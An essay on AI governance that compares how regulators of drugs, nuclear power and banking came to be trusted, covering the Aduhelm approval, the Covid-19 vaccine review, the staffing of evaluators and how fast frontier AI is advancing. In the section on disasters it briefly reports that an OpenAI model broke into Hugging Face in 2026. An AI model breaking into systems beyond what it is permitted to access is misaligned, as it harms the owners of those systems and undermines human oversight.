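| Nuclear power | About 1970 | 1954 | 1975 | 1979 | 25 years |
| Banking | About 1830 | 1863 | 1988 | 1992 | 129 years |
| Frontier AI | 2023 | 2024 | None yet | None yet | Unknown |

The dates of first wide use are rough. For drugs, the test is the FDA's rule on adequate and well-controlled studies, which the Supreme Court upheld three years after the agency issued it. For nuclear power, it is the method of the Reactor Safety Study, which German researchers applied to a German reactor in a government-sponsored study in 1979. Federal officials could examine national banks from 1863, but the first detailed international capital test was the Basel accord of 1988, which banks had to meet by the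 end of 1992.

ChatGPT's first full year was 2023, and the EU's AI Act became law in 2024. No public authority has yet published a detailed test for catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and companies have had only their own tests. China's pass mark for chatbots is detailed, but it mostly concerns forbidden content.

In the older industries, most of the wait for a trusted standard came before a detailed test existed: 64 of the 67 years for drugs, 21 of the 25 for nuclear power and 125 of the 129 for banking. Once there was a usable test, someone important accepted it within three or four years. Part of the delay was scientific. Carpenter estimated in 2024 that researchers in medicine and pharmacology needed a century or more to learn what can go wrong with most drugs and how often.

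Other reasonable start and end dates give very different results. In 1962 Congress first required proof that new drugs work, and in 1983 it first explicitly told regulators to set minimum capital for banks. Counting from those laws, drugs took 11 years and banks nine. The NRC adopted a general policy of using probabilistic risk assessment in 1995. If that counts as acceptance, nuclear power took 41 years, including 20 after the test existed, and the pattern of quick acceptance no longer holds.

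Frontier AI regulation is not yet late by any of these measures. The first major AI law was passed about a year after the technology came into wide use, while American drug law took decades. Nuclear power is the only one of the four that had a law before it was widely used, because the government had developed the technology.

### Where credibility comes from

Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power*, is the best-known account of how an agency earns trust. In a draft of the book, Carpenter (2007) argues that the FDA is powerful largely because its reputation "inspires praise and fear". The finished book, published in 2010, divides reputation into four parts: whether an agency gets results, protects people, has expert staff and follows fair procedures. Scientists, judges, companies, politicians and patients each care about a different mix of these, so an agency earns deference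 by satisfying several audiences at once.

The history of drug approval fits this theory well. Frances Kelsey's resistance to thalidomide convinced the public that the FDA was protecting them. The 1970 rule set a scientific standard that researchers could respect and a published procedure that judges could uphold. Companies learned that the agency would reject weak applications, so they had a reason to follow even its non-binding advice. Carpenter adds that regulators in dozens of countries model themselves on the FDA or define themselves against it, although American law has no force there.

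The theory that a strong reputation explains deference is hard to test, because deference is also the main sign of a strong reputation. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, praises the history but finds it less useful for understanding what motivates regulators. At least three other explanations are worth considering.

Disasters may have created such demand for strict rules that any competent agency would have gained power, and Carpenter accepts part of this explanation. According to the legal scholarship review site Jotwell, his book credits "policy tragedies" with helping to produce both the major drug laws and the FDA's reputation. But thalidomide did far more harm in West Germany than in the United States, and West Germany did not pass a law requiring proof that drugs work until 1976, 14 years after Congress did. A disaster can also hurt a regulator,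 as Three Mile Island hurt the NRC.

Histories of disasters that led to reform are also a biased sample, because people remember the disasters that changed the law. In the 1930s many Americans took dinitrophenol, a weight-loss drug that gave some users cataracts and killed others. Congress already had a bill to replace the 1906 drug act but didn't pass it until after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, and few people now remember dinitrophenol. A fair test would list every serious drug disaster and count how many led to reform. If three out of 20 did, a history of only those three would make disaster look like a reliable cause of reform, even though the other 17 led to none. Since an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the federal government has produced a voluntary accord but no binding safety law.

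A regulator's legal power to refuse a product explains why companies test it better than the regulator's reputation does. The FDA also oversees dietary supplements, but companies can sell these without its approval and rarely run the kind of trials that drug companies do. The agency's reputation is much the same in both markets, so reputation alone does not produce the evidence. Legal power alone is not enough to keep public trust, however. The AEC could refuse a licence to any reactor, but it lost that trust by hiding unwelcome findings, and Congress abolished it.

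Britain's AI Security Institute has a good reputation but no power to refuse anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and count similar bodies in ten other countries after only three years. They warn that its early access to models has been under threat. An evaluator can apparently earn respect quickly without legal power, but it may lose the access it needs to continue its work.

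The last rival explanation is that companies want a trusted seal. Patients cannot run their own clinical trials, so a company with a good drug gains from an approval that doctors believe. This may explain why firms put up with a demanding test. But the seal is valuable only if buyers already trust the agency, so this explanation also depends on the agency's reputation. In 2021 the FDA approved a drug that many buyers did not trust.

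### The approval of Aduhelm

Biogen stopped two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in March 2019, after an independent analysis found that they would probably fail. The company and the FDA then re-examined the data together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), by the staff of two House committees, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between them over the next year. Nobody knows the full number because the FDA did not keep a clear record.

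In November 2020 the FDA and Biogen presented a joint briefing document to the agency's outside advisers, although statisticians inside the FDA had doubts about the data. None of the 11 advisers voted for approval. In April 2021 an internal FDA council also looked unfavourably on approving the drug by the normal route.

The agency then switched to accelerated approval, which accepts an indirect sign that a drug is reasonably likely to help. Here the sign was a reduction in amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. The FDA had considered the drug under the normal standard for nine months. In June, after three weeks under the accelerated standard, it approved the drug without ever asking its advisers about the change. The first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although Biogen had tested the drug only in people in the early stages of the disease. The FDA narrowed the label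 a month later.

In Carpenter's terms, the agency had damaged its reputation for expertise, for protecting patients and for fair procedure. Three advisers resigned, and one of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, said that such steps damage the FDA's credibility and the trust of patients and physicians (Fortune, 2022). Several major hospitals and the veterans' health service declined to offer the drug, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, covered it only for patients in approved studies. Biogen had forecast peak revenue of up to $18 billion a year from the drug, but earned $3 million from it in 2021.

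Those sales figures are good evidence that legal permission is not all that matters. They reflect price as well as distrust. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year, and even a trusted drug would have met resistance at that price.

The damage was also limited. *Closing The Books On Aduhelm*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, predicted that the House report would be shelved. In 2023 the FDA fully approved a related drug, Leqembi, after a completed trial showed a modest benefit and the advisers supported it unanimously, and Medicare agreed to pay for it. Buyers had rejected one decision without giving up on the agency, and the advisers' public vote had helped them separate the two. Hospitals deciding whether to use an AI model would find it harder to separate a bad decision from a bad evaluator if the evaluator's doubts were in a redacted annex.

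### A vaccine review in three weeks

Developing a vaccine typically takes ten years or longer, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech asked the FDA to authorise their Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use on 20 November 2020, and the reviewers finished 21 days later, on 11 December. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020) lists just 14 people on the review team.

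The companies knew the pass mark before they had the results. A vaccine had to cut cases by at least 50%, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%, and the typical participant needed two months of follow-up after the last dose. Pfizer's main analysis compared two groups of about 18,000 people. There were 162 cases among those who received a placebo and eight among those who received the vaccine, so the vaccine's efficacy was about

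1 − 8/162 ≈ 0.95, or 95%

The FDA's advisers met in public and voted 17 to 4 in favour of the vaccine, with one abstention. The legal standard was lower than for full approval, since the FDA only had to find it reasonable to believe that the vaccine might be effective. But the reviewers based that finding on "adequate and well-controlled trials", almost the same words Congress used in 1962.

Other vaccine makers could use existing clinics and laboratories. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* (Mena Lora, Long and colleagues, 2023) describes how the government joined four research networks, three of them built for HIV, into a single system in the spring of 2020. That system supported five large trials, which used similar definitions of the disease and shared one safety board of 11 experts.

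Money also helped. By the end of 2020, the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines, according to the GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Companies could overlap the stages of testing and start large-scale production before they knew whether a vaccine worked. The GAO found that development otherwise generally followed traditional practice. *Lessons for the HIV response from structural innovations catalysed by COVID-19* cites an estimate that more efficient operations cut the time needed for trial results by at least 70%, but says some of the methods cost too much for routine use.

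An AI regulator could prepare in a similar way by agreeing on tests, hiring staff and securing access to models before an emergency. But for the gravest risks, it would still have no outcome as easy to count as the one vaccine reviewers used, which was cases of illness identified by symptoms and a swab test.

### Staff, budgets and pay

AI evaluators have far fewer people and much less money than the older regulators. The figures for the FDA and the NRC are approximate and date from around 2024.

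| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | About 19,000, before some 3,500 job cuts in 2025 | About $7 billion, nearly half of it from industry fees | Mostly federal scales, with higher pay for some scientists |
| NRC | About 2,800 | Over $900 million, mostly from industry fees | Federal scales |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | £66 million | Most offers between £65,000 and £145,000 |
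| CAISI | Very small | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Federal scales |

The FDA's total exaggerates the difference, because the agency also regulates food, tobacco and much else. Fourteen people could review a vaccine in three weeks partly because their organisation had already reviewed many others. Bank supervision may be a better guide to what continuous oversight requires. Carpenter puts the number of American bank examiners at more than 60,000 in 2022, though the official job category includes some who work for private firms.

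The main American federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, about a fifth of the $1 million a year that Thomas proposes for an industry body's engineers. Even so, Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited well. It lists a chief technology officer who led OpenAI's governance team, and a chief scientist and a research director who between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit it with attracting top technical staff despite paying less than private companies. Interesting work and early access to models seem to be able to make up for some of the difference in pay.

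Public evaluators hire people who learned how frontier models work at the companies that build them, but most people with that experience still work at those companies. The FDA depends less on industry for expertise because universities and hospitals train many scientists who can run or judge a clinical trial without joining a drug company.

The American centre is in a weaker position than the British one. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House. If Carpenter is right about how agencies earn deference, the failure to publish may do more lasting harm than the small budget, because scientists cannot respect work they never see and companies may suspect that a finding reflects politics.

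### What follows from the pace of AI

In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the best open models did about as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both findings suggest that there is less time to write rules than there was a year ago.

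Pfizer's vaccine took about 11 months from the start of the project to authorisation. If a regulator took that long to produce a standard for a dangerous new cyber ability in a closed model, an open model would probably have the same ability months before the standard arrived, given the current gap between closed and open models. The shortest interval in the older industries was nine years, which is at least 15 times as long as that gap.

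Some standards age more slowly. The FDA's 1970 rule works for drugs that nobody had imagined then, because it describes a fair comparison and does not depend on any particular substance. A duty to keep test records or admit inspectors could likewise last for decades, even though a list of jailbreaks may be useless within months.

Some people argue that developers must write provisional standards because public ones will come too late. The evidence for this is strong where public rules depend on broad agreement. Europe's first harmonised AI standard came more than three years after it was requested, and Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less time than that. But public bodies can move faster by using other procedures. Experts wrote the EU's code of practice in a little over nine months, and the FDA set its pass mark for Covid-19 vaccines during the first year of the pandemic.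 Speed is a good reason to let developers propose the first tests, but a legislature can set a level of tolerable risk without first inventing a new evaluation.

Others conclude the opposite, that public bodies should step in early because private standards become hard to replace if they come first. Finance gives the best evidence. American bank regulators began to rely on private credit ratings in 1936, and Congress did not order them to stop until 2010. Banks developed value-at-risk for their own use, and regulators built it into capital rules in 1996. The Basel Committee agreed on a replacement in 2016, but American agencies were still only proposing to adopt it in 2026.

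The wording of AI companies' standards has not become fixed, since Anthropic abandoned its central promise after less than three years. The division of labour between regulators and companies may be getting harder to change, though. California's law and the European code both require the kind of framework that companies invented, and both let developers set their own thresholds. Carpenter suggests that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, but this is conjecture, and the field is too young to test it. The finance examples are also biased in the same way as stories about disasters, because credit ratings and value-at-risk are well known for having lasted, and nobody has counted the private standards that regulators replaced without much trouble.
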